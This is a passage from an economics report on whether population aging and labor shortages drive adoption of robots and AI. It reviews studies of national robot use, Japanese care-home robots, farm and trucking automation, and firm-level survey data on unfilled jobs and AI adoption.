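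Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a slightly larger effect of aging on robot use when they predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984 to remove the influence of migration. South Korea, which was aging fastest and adding the most robots, does not account for the result by itself.

Countries with low birth rates might still have bought robots for other reasons, such as having good engineers. Comparing each country with itself over time helps test this. Countries added robots faster in whichever period they aged faster, 1993 to 2005 or 2005 to 2014. The estimated effect is about as large as in the main comparison, but much less precise. Aging between 1950 and 1990 also did not predict robot adoption after 1993, although it probably would have if aging were only a sign of some lasting national trait.

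### Aging in American local labor markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the test on 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labor markets. They had no count of robots for these zones, so they recorded whether each had a robot integrator, a company that installs, programs and maintains robots. About 20 percent of the zones had one. A 10-point rise in the ratio of older to middle-aged people made a zone 6.45 percentage points more likely to have an integrator.

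This result depends heavily on the instrumental variable. Without it, the same rise in aging is associated with an increase of only about 1.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A likely reason is that Americans move between regions much more than people move between countries. If young workers move to places with expanding factories, those places will be both young and automated, which hides any effect of aging. Predicting age from past local birth rates removes this problem only if those birth rates had no other connection with where integrators later opened.

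### Why aging makes factory work more expensive

The explanation starts with the age of factory workers. In American census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55. Workers below that age are also the ones that robots replace. In American areas with more exposure to robots, employment and pay fell mainly among people aged 35 to 54, with mild effects for people over 55 and none for those over 65.

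In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a shortage of middle-aged workers leads to automation only by raising their wages, and wage data give this some support. Manufacturing pay rose relative to other pay in countries that aged faster. The same happened in American commuting zones that aged faster, most of all for blue-collar workers. The evidence on the pay of middle-aged workers specifically is weaker.

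The data cannot rule out a separate role for unfilled jobs, especially in Germany, where pay responds only weakly to vacancies.

Differences between industries also fit the explanation. A 10-point rise in aging added about 0.25 robots a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which employ relatively few older people, but only 0.05 in textiles, which employ more. A general preference for modern machinery in aging countries should have increased robot use more evenly across these industries.

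### Slower population growth

In a 2017 paper, the economists Abeliansky and Prettner independently studied the same question, but they measured scarcity by slower population growth instead of the mix of ages. The two often occur together because low birth rates cause both, but a country can have one without the other.

| | People aged 21–55 | People aged 56 and over | Older people per 100 middle-aged |
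|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700 | 350 | 50 |
| Every age group shrinks by a tenth | 630 | 315 | 50 |
| The total stays the same, but people are older | 600 | 450 | 75 |

This hypothetical country should adopt more robots in the second row if population growth is what matters, and in the third row if age is. Acemoglu and Restrepo included both factors when they compared countries, and found no relationship between population growth and robot adoption once they had accounted for age.

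A version of the old-age dependency ratio also did not improve the prediction. Nguyen and many others use that ratio to measure labor scarcity, but it rises both when a country is short of 30-year-olds and when people live longer after retirement. It seems to be the wrong measure of labor scarcity, at least for studying factory robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that having more older people increased robot adoption about as much as having fewer middle-aged people did. This makes more sense if labor costs drive adoption than if robots only fill empty jobs, since an extra 60-year-old does not create a vacancy on the assembly line. In their model, older people do the office, sales and service work that factories also need, so having more of them makes each production worker more valuable and raises production wages.

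With only 60 countries and two such closely related causes, the test is unlikely to be the last word on population growth.

### Robots but not computers

Acemoglu and Restrepo also examined the imports of 129 countries. Aging countries imported more robots, automatic welding machines, computer-controlled machine tools and weaving machines, relative to their other imports of equipment and parts. They did not import more manual machine tools, tractors, vending machines or computers. Countries that aged faster also had a larger share of patents in robotics, but not in computers or software.

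AI may not spread fastest in aging countries, because much of today's AI does office work on computers instead of replacing people on a production line. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that computers often help people do their existing jobs and automate only a few tasks. Scarce labor has a less certain effect on that kind of technology than on industrial robots.

A further reason is that, in their model, older people do office and service work, so aging makes these workers more plentiful and lowers their pay. A company would then have less reason to automate an accounts department in an aging country than in a young one, but more reason to automate a factory.

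But the model leaves out retirement. As large generations pass 65, accountants and clerks become scarcer too. AI can also take over more of an office worker's tasks than the computers countries imported between 1990 and 2015 could. The finding about computers therefore doesn't show that aging has no effect on AI adoption, and studies of individual firms test this more directly. But the finding does mean that the effect on robots is a poor basis for estimating the effect on office AI.

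The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that AI and machine vision are expanding what robots can do and that easier programming makes them cheaper to install. If aging increases demand for robots, it should also increase demand for the AI that controls them.

### Robot use in 2025

The latest figures show roughly the same ranking of countries. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and the federation's own release gives the number installed during the year.

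| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change in installations from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 469 | Just under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 | −19% |
| United States | 323 | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| China | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |

The world average was 152. South Korea, Germany and Japan are still well ahead of the United States, as one would expect from their aging populations. Yet robot installations fell in all three in 2025 and rose in the United States, which overtook Japan as the second-largest market.

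A single year is not strong evidence against the role of aging. Populations age too gradually to explain why a country buys a fifth fewer robots than the year before, and carmakers' investment plans influence such swings more. South Korea's record is harder to reconcile with a role for aging, because annual installations there have stayed at about 31,000 since 2019 even though the country is aging very fast. Continued aging does not seem to guarantee that a country will buy more robots each year, at least once its factories already have so many.

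Small changes in these figures may also reflect how the International Federation of Robotics calculates them. Its *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas* put South Korea at 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024. A drop to 1,066 within a year is much more likely to come from revised data than from factories removing an eighth of their robots.

### Cars, electronics, unions and savings

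The federation attributes South Korea's lead more simply to its large electronics and car industries, the two industries that buy the most robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same industries across 58 countries. Even within an industry, countries that aged faster installed more robots, so the mix of industries cannot fully explain why aging countries use more robots. Aging also had a larger effect in the industries that were easiest to automate, including cars and electronics. An aging country with a big car industry would therefore add more robots than an aging country without one.

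However, the data divide the entire economy into only 19 industries, so a chip plant and a workshop that assembles cables might both count as electronics despite having little in common. South Korea has more than twice as many robots per employee as Japan, which also has a very old population. Aging alone could hardly produce a gap that wide, and differences within industries could help explain it.

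Unions are another possible cause of robot adoption, since countries with more union members adopted more robots. Sweden, which has strong unions, ranks fifth in the world with 392 robots per 10,000 employees, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). But the effect of aging hardly changed when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for union bargaining, job protection and labor taxes. They think these institutions encourage automation by raising the cost of labor. If so, unions have much the same effect as higher minimum wages.

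Aging might also make machines cheaper to finance, because older people have more savings to lend. Acemoglu and Restrepo reject this explanation for several reasons. Money moves easily between rich countries, so savings in Germany can pay for robots in the United States. Cheaper finance should also have increased purchases of all kinds of equipment, but aging countries bought more of only certain kinds. It also would not explain why aging countries export so many robots.

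### China's rapid growth at lower wages

Expensive labor explains robot adoption least well in China. Its factory wages are well below those in Germany or the United States, yet it installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025.

China's total is so large partly because it has so many factory workers. The federation estimated that China had about 2 million robots in 2024, or 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, which implies a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million. China therefore installed about 3 robots for every thousand of these workers in 2025, when its installations totaled 354,000. The same calculation for Japan gives about 3.6, even after its installations had fallen by a fifth.

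Older figures made China look much more automated than current ones do. The International Federation of Robotics' *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) reported 322 robots per 10,000 employees in China, and its *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world. The federation then switched to updated Chinese employment data, and China fell to 22nd place. It has since risen to 19th. On the current figures, China has about 60 percent as many robots per worker as the United States, as one would expect of a country with lower wages.

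The number of robots per worker in China grew by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, compared with 24 percent in North America. China is aging too, but no workforce ages fast enough to explain that much growth in five years.

Government policy is one likely reason. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. Subsidies make robots cheaper for factories, which can then justify buying them at lower wages. The strategy came too late to affect Acemoglu and Restrepo's results, which end in 2014, but other countries may have had earlier programs. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of policies that stayed the same, but not of policies introduced during the period. Some governments may also subsidize robots because their populations are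 aging, in which case the subsidy is part of how aging leads to automation.

The price of robots may matter as well. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025. If they charge less than foreign competitors, robots could become worth buying even where wages have not risen and workers are easy to hire. Rising pay probably contributed to adoption too, since Chinese minimum wages had a much larger effect on robot adoption after 2007 than before.

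Xinhua also reports that the federation expects labor shortages caused by demographic change to keep increasing Chinese demand for robots. That may prove right, but policy and cheaper robots seem more plausible as the main causes of the growth since 2020, with labor scarcity a lesser cause.

### German and American workers

Whether a country automates because it is aging may also affect how its workers fare. *Companies' adoption of robots is partly due to shortages in middle-aged labor* (Dizikes, 2021) reports that robots in Germany mostly made up for missing workers, while more of those in the United States displaced existing workers. Acemoglu told Dizikes that this was "a potential explanation" for why workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea had fared better than those in the United States.

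In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, when a country develops and adopts automation because its own population is aging, wages never end up lower than before. A country that adopts the same machines because they have become available from abroad can end up with lower wages and fewer jobs. A fruit grower's pickers likewise earn more than before if they have become scarce, but lose work if the picking machine has become cheaper.

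The United States may be using robots designed for countries with older workforces. Germany and Japan made and exported more than 80 percent of the robots that factories worldwide installed in 2017, and American companies could buy them.

The evidence on jobs fits this account. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in earlier work that American areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay between 1990 and 2007. Their slides cite a study of Germany by Dauth and colleagues that found no such effect.

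Comparing Germany with the United States is not enough to show that aging explains why robots displaced fewer workers in Germany. German workers have stronger unions and more job protection, which could have saved jobs regardless of why companies bought robots. Germany also has six major robot manufacturers, compared with one in the United States, so its workers were more likely to benefit from building the machines. A better test would compare areas within one country. If aging is the explanation, a robot in a fast-aging part of Ohio should displace fewer people than the same robot in a part of Texas with plenty of young workers.

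## Robots in care homes, farms and trucking that report shortages

Aging countries use more robots in their factories, but many of the employers who complain most about hiring run care homes, fruit farms and trucking companies. Some machines have spread quickly in these industries, while others have spread slowly or hardly at all, which suggests that a shortage of workers is not enough to bring in machines. Labor scarcity in this section mostly means that employers report trouble hiring, sometimes backed by counts of vacancies per applicant.

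### Care robots in Japan

Care work in Japan has about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the economy-wide average, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). The government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Yet care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 percent more than the average minimum wage. The government sets the price of care, so nursing homes can't charge residents more to raise wages. Most homes are also nearly full, so they can't easily earn more by taking in more residents.

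Care workers' low pay makes it hard for a machine to compete with them on cost. But a care home that cannot fill a post, or a fruit grower who cannot find pickers, may be willing to pay more for a machine than a worker's wage.

Eggleston and colleagues used a national survey of 857 nursing homes to see which ones had bought robots. The survey used an official definition of a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, makes a decision and acts on it. About 26 percent of the homes had at least one in 2017, up from 17.6 percent in the previous year's survey. The most common kind, found in 15 percent of homes, monitors residents with video or a sensor pad in the bed and alerts staff when someone gets up or falls. About 8 percent of homes had robots that help staff lift residents, including some that staff wear like a suit.

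About three-quarters of homes had no robot, even though care workers were hard to hire. Homes with robots were about as likely to report trouble retaining staff (about 31 percent) as those without (33 percent). Homes with robots were larger, with an average of 48 care workers compared with 40, and were more likely to have a personnel manager and other equipment, such as wheelchair lifts. The robots may have eased some homes' staffing problems by the time of the survey, which would make scarcity look less important than it was.

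### Subsidies for care robots

Subsidies explain some of the difference. Japan's prefectures (regional governments) began subsidizing care homes' robot purchases in 2015. By 2017 they typically paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). That would have covered half the price of a 200,000-yen bed sensor but only a tenth of the price of a million-yen lifting machine.

Some prefectures planned to subsidize many robots and others none. A nursing home was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a robot for each additional robot its prefecture planned to subsidize per ten homes. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets, so homes facing comparable shortages bought more robots where the government paid part of the cost.

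A weakness of this comparison is that some prefectures may have planned more subsidies because their nursing homes already wanted robots. Municipalities ask homes about their plans to buy robots before requesting the money, and prefectures build their plans from those requests. Eggleston and colleagues also couldn't repeat the analysis for 2018, because subsidies had by then spread to so many prefectures that too little variation remained.

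### Effects on staff, pay and retention

Eggleston and colleagues used the planned subsidies as an instrumental variable to estimate how robots affected staffing. They found that robots increased the number of care workers by about 28 percent and the number of nurses by about 39 percent. All of the increase was in part-time, temporary and other flexible jobs, with no clear change in the number of regular employees.

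The survey counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would appear to have grown. The estimates are also much larger than the gap between homes with and without robots. After adjustment for the number of residents, their care needs and other differences, homes with robots had only about 4 percent more care workers and 7 percent more nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes in areas where hiring is hard have fewer staff and are also more likely to buy robots, which hides the benefit when the two groups are compared. If they are right, scarcity did push some homes toward robots. But the estimates would also be too large if prefectures planned more subsidies where homes were already expanding.

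In the original version of their study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots slightly lowered monthly pay, but only for regular nurses. The 2026 version suggests this may be because nurses in homes with robots work fewer night shifts. Lower pay would then reflect less work, but the survey lacks the data on hours needed to confirm this.

Robots also made homes about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble retaining staff. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 50 points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. An effect on retention is plausible because one in seven people who quit care work cited back pain. In a separate 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, at least 85 percent agreed that lifting robots reduced physical strain on staff.

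This suggests that scarcity can also encourage care homes to adopt robots to keep staff, rather than to fill vacancies. Most of these robots can't do a care worker's job, but they can make it bearable enough that current staff stay.

### Later studies of care homes

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a follow-up with newer data, supports the finding on retention. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed the same homes repeatedly between 2020 and 2022. Homes that adopted robots had more staff and kept them longer, and their residents had fewer pressure sores and spent less time in restraints. The University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute reports that these homes wanted more part-time, less experienced workers and fewer experienced ones. In a research brief, however, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report more falls in homes with robots that help residents move around. These are correlations, so better-run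 homes may simply have bought more robots.

A 2021 lottery provides a cleaner test. One metropolitan prefecture drew lots to decide which care facilities could get a robot subsidy, and 72 of 200 won. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* compares the winners with the losers through 2023. From 2020 to 2021, the number of care workers at the winning facilities fell by about 1.1 relative to the losers, and the gap then shrank. The winners' share of part-time staff also fell slightly more, whereas Eggleston and colleagues had found growth in part-time jobs.

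The lottery chose winners at random, so homes' own plans should not bias the comparison between winners and losers. But the fall is only just distinguishable from zero, and it is small, at less than 3 percent for a home with 42 care workers, the 2017 average. Winners did not have to buy a robot, and losers could buy one at full price, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The studies give little reason to think that care robots replace many workers or create many jobs.

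Managers report a shortage of money more clearly than a shortage of workers as the reason they don't use robots. *Determinants of Employing Foreign Workers and Introducing Robots* (Kato, 2025) analyzed a 2019 survey of about 9,100 care providers, including home-care and day-care services. About 75 percent had no robots, and the main reason they gave was lack of budget. Providers that lost more staff were somewhat more likely to use robots, as one would expect if scarcity mattered, but this too is a correlation.

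A nationwide survey in Taiwan, *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities*, describes similar limits. Nearly half of the facilities had adopted smart care technology or planned to within a year, and a government incentive program may have encouraged adoption. Small facilities were the most sensitive to cost.

Care homes may get little use out of a robot even if it is free. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites a report that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic care equipment did not seem to use it effectively. In a survey of 311 facilities cited in *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, 52 percent used sliding boards, which help staff move a person from bed to wheelchair, and under 3 percent used wearable lifting suits. Both are meant to reduce back pain among staff, but the board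 is much simpler. The anthropologist James Wright studied care robots in Japan for 18 months and concluded that robots alone can't yet solve the care crisis, as *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024) recounts.

### Milking cows and picking fruit

Dairy farms, unlike care homes, can buy a robot that does a whole job. A cow walks into a stall, sensors find her teats and a mechanical arm attaches the milking cups. Dutch farms installed the first commercial models in 1992, and milking robots have since become common in northern Europe. One robot milks about 60 cows and typically costs $150,000 to $250,000.

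American dairies have been slower to buy milking robots, even though they have an unusually hard time hiring legally. The H-2A visa, which lets American farms bring in foreign workers, covers only seasonal or temporary jobs, and cows need milking all year. But large American dairies can use milking parlors where each worker handles many cows, so a robot saves them less. In northern Europe, the buyer is often a family that does its own milking and wants more flexible hours. Such a family has no vacancy to fill and pays no milker's wage, so vacancy counts and wage figures would not predict its decision very well.

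Picking fruit is harder to automate. Strawberries ripen at different times, grow under leaves and bruise easily. Apples are sturdier, but a robot still has to reach them through branches and pick fast enough to pay for itself. Abundant Robotics, a California company whose machine picked apples by suction, closed in 2021 after failing to win enough business.

Fruit-picking robots also stand idle for most of the year. Suppose a milking robot and a strawberry-picking robot each cost $40,000 a year to own.

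| | Milking robot | Strawberry robot |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work a year | 365 | 100 |
| Hours of work a day | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of ownership per hour of work | $5.50 | $40 |

The strawberry robot in this example competes with H-2A guest workers, whom American fruit growers can hire because the work is seasonal. The government approved about 385,000 H-2A jobs in fiscal year 2024. In California, employers had to pay these workers at least $19.97 an hour in 2025, plus housing and travel. Based on wages alone, the robot would have to pick about as fast as two people to cover its cost of ownership.

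Stricter immigration enforcement in 2025 made farm labor scarcer, which should have encouraged growers to buy machines. But in October 2025 the Department of Labor lowered the minimum pay for guest workers, partly because it feared that losing unauthorized workers would disrupt food production. Cheaper guest workers give growers a reason to delay buying machines. A rise in robot purchases since then would be hard to attribute to enforcement alone, and a fall would not show that scarcity has no effect. Growers whose crops had no harvesting machine in 1964 mostly produced less when they lost their workers, and strawberry growers without a good robot may also produce less.

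### Truck drivers and driverless trucks

People disagree about whether trucking has a driver shortage. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, had been warning of shortages for decades when it estimated in 2021 that the United States was short about 80,000 drivers and could be short 160,000 by 2030.

The economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco examined the reported shortage of truck drivers in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), using federal data on pay and on moves between occupations. They found that drivers earned more than people in comparable blue-collar jobs, and that workers moved in and out of trucking much as they did in other occupations. The market was often tight, but they saw no reason why higher pay would not attract more drivers over time.

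Part of the disagreement comes from turnover. Large companies that haul full loads over long distances have often lost more than 90 percent of their drivers a year. A company with 1,000 trucks and 90 percent turnover has to hire 900 drivers a year, even if every truck always has a driver. Many of the people who leave go to drive for another company, but to recruiters the constant hiring looks like a shortage. Better pay or more nights at home might keep drivers from leaving.

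Burks and Monaco studied the market as a whole, so their results don't rule out real shortages in some places or kinds of trucking. But the results make it hard to argue that companies need driverless trucks because nobody will do the work.

The first commercial driverless routes were in Texas. Aurora Innovation began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the truck, although Aurora said its system did not need one. Kodiak Robotics supplied driverless trucks that carry sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, largely on private roads.

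Much of Aurora's business case would hold without the driver shortage it cites. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off. A 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour takes almost 17 hours of driving, so a driver working alone needs at least 27 hours. A driverless truck could arrive 10 hours earlier and start another trip. Drivers' wages and benefits also make up about two-fifths of the cost of running a truck, so driverless trucks could save a lot of money if the technology is cheap enough.

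The timing of Aurora's launch also suggests that savings matter more than scarcity. The company started its service during a long slump in freight, when trucking companies needed fewer drivers than in 2021. Until then, its main obstacle had been building a truck that could drive itself safely, and a driver shortage could not remove that obstacle.

### Unstaffed shops in South Korea

South Korea had about 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026). They include cafes, noodle restaurants, florists and pet supply stores. The payments company Samsung Card estimates that their number quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

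Their owners cite rising wages and difficulty finding suitable staff. Kim Dongjin, who runs Lounge X, a chain of cafes where a robot arm makes the coffee, says the number of baristas in their early twenties is falling drastically. Eight of the chain's twelve cafes operate entirely without staff, but human employees still prepare drinks in the other four, so the company can evidently find some baristas.

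Many of these shops need little or no robotics, since customers can pick up a bunch of flowers and pay at a machine. They depend more on customers' honesty, and South Korea has little petty crime. A florist in a city with more theft could still need someone behind the counter, even with the same wages and lack of applicants.

Most of the shops also stay open around the clock. Staffing a shop for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time workers, and a cafe with a handful of customers at 3 a.m. could hardly afford that even if applicants were plentiful. Some of this automation therefore does work that nobody would have done at any realistic wage, so during those hours it neither replaces a worker nor fills a vacancy.

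### Japan's target of ten million robots

In March 2026 a committee of Japanese ministries published *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (AI Robotics Strategy), which sets a target of about 10 million AI robots in use in Japan by 2040. That is roughly twice the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide use today. The robots would work in 18 fields, including care, farming, construction, restaurants and defense. The ministries give labor shortages as a main reason. In News On Japan's *Hitachi Turns to AI to Ease Labor Shortages*, Hitachi's chief executive cites a projection that Japan will be short 11 million workers by 2040.

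Besides filling empty jobs, the ministries want to build an export industry. They aim for more than 30 percent of a world market in multipurpose robots that they expect to reach 60 trillion yen by 2040.

Japan's earlier robot plans, from 2015 and 2019, produced trials and some early successes, but the ministries concede that robots did not spread as widely as hoped. They attribute this partly to high installation and running costs and to robots' limited ability to cope with changing surroundings. There were also too few companies that could fit robots into workplaces that were difficult to automate. A lack of unfilled jobs did not cause any of these problems.

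Japan's labor shortage did not give it a strong service-robot industry either. Japanese companies had 66 percent of the world market for industrial robots in 2022 but only 12 percent for service robots, according to the industry ministry's briefing *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (METI, 2026). The ministries attribute this to a vicious circle in which manufacturers won't build robots in large numbers without enough buyers, and prices stay too high to attract buyers until robots are built in large numbers. A labor shortage that makes many employers want robots doesn't break the circle if few can afford one at today's price.

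Japan's government plans to support early adopters. It also plans to buy robots itself for disaster response, construction and defense, so that manufacturers can count on steady demand, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*. If larger production runs lower prices, a temporary subsidy could lead to purchases that continue after it ends.

But money can't make up for a robot that doesn't work well enough. *ＡＩロボティクス戦略 概要* (2026), the official overview, lists technical problems separately from costs and gaps in safety rules. The government will start with tasks such as inspection, cleaning and moving goods, and expects tasks that need nimble fingers to take until about 2030 or later. Much hands-on care, such as dressing and washing people, falls into the later group. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) notes that AI robots' performance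 in real workplaces is still limited.

In a hypothetical care home, each machine that worked would be worth 600,000 yen a year, or 900,000 yen if the home could not fill a post.

| Machine | Yearly cost | Normal hiring | Normal hiring, 300,000-yen yearly subsidy | Unfilled post, no subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sensor that works | 500,000 yen | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Lifting robot that works | 800,000 yen | Doesn't buy | Buys | Buys |
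| Bathing robot that isn't safe | 800,000 yen | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

The shortage changes only the decision about the lifting robot, and a subsidy would have changed it too. Many of the providers in Kato's survey said they had no money to spend, and a home in that position might not buy the robot without the subsidy, even with an unfilled post. The home has to wait for better engineering before it buys the bathing robot. AI that gives robots better control of their hands could therefore speed up adoption in care more than a worsening shortage would, as long as homes whose income the government fixes can also afford the machines.

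## Company data on unfilled jobs and AI adoption

Employers in care, farming and trucking can struggle to hire for years without buying machines. To test whether AI is different, economists have compared thousands of companies to see if those facing scarcer labor were more likely to adopt it. They measure scarcity by the age of a country's population, the number of jobs a company failed to fill, or how often its managers talk about labor problems. Only the count of unfilled jobs comes close to measuring a shortage like that of a fruit grower who can't find pickers, because the other measures also reflect rising wages.

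### Aging and adoption in 144 countries

Nguyen used the World Bank's surveys of private companies, which ask managers to describe recent improvements in how their firms work. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, read the 14,001 answers and identified the 1,656 firms that described adopting AI, automation or robots. One Romanian firm, for example, had used AI software to replace an operator who checked circuit boards. Nguyen classified 50 answers by hand, and 45 of those classifications matched Claude's.

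Firms were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted one of these technologies where the old-age dependency ratio was ten points higher, after accounting for national income, internet use, region, firm size and sector. Only 1.9 percent of firms had adopted any, so 0.6 points is a relative increase of about 30 percent. Firm size made a bigger difference, as firms with at least 100 employees were 1.9 points more likely to adopt than those with fewer than 20.

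Most of this result reflects robots, automatic production lines and similar equipment, which 87 percent of adopters described. Only the other 221 firms mentioned AI explicitly. For AI alone, an old-age dependency ratio ten points higher was associated with about 0.1 percentage points more adoption, on a base of 0.25 percent. That effect is large in relative terms but just short of conventional statistical significance. It is still notable because Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that aging countries imported more robots but not more computers.

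Service firms were more likely than manufacturers to mention AI by name. This shows where firms use AI, but it doesn't show that aging encourages AI use in services. On the broad measure, aging had a clear effect only in manufacturing.

With the instrument based on each country's age structure in 2000, the effect rises from 0.7 to 0.9 points. (These figures follow from the paper's coefficients, but its text gives figures ten times smaller.) The instrument rules out recent technology having changed the age of the population, but lasting national differences could still affect the result, since countries that had many middle-aged people in 2000 may have had better schools or governments for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, but Nguyen used only one round of surveys.

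Several checks weaken the result. When Nguyen weighted the sample to represent each country's firms, the effect shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the result may apply more to large firms than to typical ones. The effect was also unclear within the 27 advanced economies, though their populations differ less in age. Slower growth in the number of working-age people did not predict adoption, which fits poorly with the idea that firms adopt AI because workers are becoming scarcer.

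Aging may also affect the supply of AI. Firms in older countries were more likely to sell products that use AI or automation. Only 82 firms both sold such products and adopted the technology in their own work. A company in a younger country could buy these products just because they are cheap, as with Japanese robots.

### Labor costs in older countries

Nguyen also used the surveys' data on pay and sales to check whether aging makes labor more expensive. A ten-point higher old-age dependency ratio was associated with about 41 percent higher pay per worker, even after accounting for national income. But output per worker was also about 44 percent higher, so firms in older countries spent roughly the same share of their sales on labor as firms in younger ones. By this rough measure, the effective wage was no higher in older countries.

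Fewer than 2 percent of firms reported recent automation, which could hardly have raised average output per worker by 44 percent. Nguyen suggests that firms in older countries had already replaced some workers with machines, which raised the output of the rest. That may be true of machinery bought long ago.

Nguyen estimates that the effect of aging was roughly a third stronger in a firm that spends 40 percent of its sales on labor than in one that spends 10 percent. A cost motive would explain this, because firms with large wage bills save the most by replacing workers when pay rises. Vacancies could also explain it, since these firms usually have more jobs to fill.

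Nguyen found no clear sign that firms with high labor costs adopt more regardless of aging, as they would if firms automated wherever they could save on wages. However, the surveys measured labor costs after adoption, when the new technology might already have reduced them.

Firms in countries with older populations were also more likely to name a poorly educated workforce as their biggest obstacle. Nguyen treats this as a sign of scarce labor but accepts that it could reflect bad schools. Aging was linked to both the complaint and adoption, but the results don't show that the firms that complained were the ones that adopted.

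### Unfilled jobs at German companies

The German data measure labor scarcity at each firm by the number of jobs not filled as planned in 2017. Carioli and colleagues excluded firms that had adopted AI earlier, so that the shortage came before the adoption. The next survey that asked about AI covered 2018, and 86 of the 2,973 firms had adopted it by then. The numbers of adopters and the figures per adopter below are calculated from the averages that Carioli and colleagues report.

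| | Some jobs not filled as planned | No such jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,095 | 1,878 |
| Firms that adopted AI | 46 | 40 |
| Share that adopted AI | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Kinds of AI per adopter | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Areas of use per adopter | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Firms with unfilled jobs were twice as likely to adopt AI. They were also larger, which explains part of the gap. After accounting for size, age, research spending, industry and other differences, Carioli and colleagues estimate that an average-sized firm with no unfilled jobs had a 2.4 percent chance of adopting AI, and that five unfilled jobs raised that chance by 2.2 percentage points.

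Even so, shortages can explain only a minority of the adoption in this sample. Of the 86 adopters, 46 had unfilled jobs. If firms with unfilled jobs had adopted AI at the same rate as the others, there would have been 23 fewer adopters, just over a quarter of the total. Adjusting for the other differences between firms shrinks the gap in adoption rates to 1.2 percentage points, or about 13 adopters. More than half of all adopters used AI in their products or services, so those not explained by shortages were not necessarily trying to save on wages.

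Carioli and colleagues also report that shortages led to broader use of AI. But their averages count firms without AI as zeros, so the averages rise whenever more firms adopt it. Among adopters, firms with and without unfilled jobs used AI about equally broadly. Shortages seem to have had more effect on whether a firm adopted AI than on how broadly the firm then used it.

The instrumental-variable estimate is about twice as large as the one from the simple comparison. As instruments, Carioli and colleagues used the number of people working for bankrupt local firms and the average number of vacancies in the same district and narrowly defined industry. The estimate depends almost entirely on the vacancies, because local bankruptcies had little effect on how easily firms filled their jobs. Local vacancies are a less credible instrument in principle, since an industry that is booming in one district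 may both hire more and invest more in AI. Many of the averages probably also come from just a few firms, so if they include the firm's own vacancies, the instrument partly measures the variable it was meant to replace.

The instrumental-variable estimate, that having any unfilled jobs raises the chance of adopting AI by 6.2 percentage points, looks too large. Only 4.2 percent of the firms with unfilled jobs adopted AI at all, so this cannot be the average effect on them. The simple comparison is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, though it is more open to other explanations.

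### Whether unfilled jobs simply mark growing firms

A company's growth could explain both its unfilled jobs and its adoption of AI. Raymond and Dillon found that before GitHub Copilot went on sale, firms that later adopted it had been hiring the equivalent of 2.8 percent of their workforce each month, compared with about 2.2 percent at other firms. The adopters' workforces grew by 10.5 percent from 2021 to 2022, while the other firms' workforces grew by 5.4 percent. In Germany, too, unfilled jobs could predict AI adoption without causing it.

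Carioli and colleagues point out that five unfilled jobs raised the chance of adoption about ten times as much as five new employees did. But their model has no measure of growth. The figure for new employees comes from the effect of firm size, so it compares larger firms with smaller ones, not expanding firms with stable ones. Also, many of the firms without unfilled jobs were probably not hiring.

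However, the German firms with unfilled jobs did not look like technology leaders. They spent 1.6 percent of their sales on research and development, compared with 2.1 percent at the other firms, and a smaller share of their staff had degrees.

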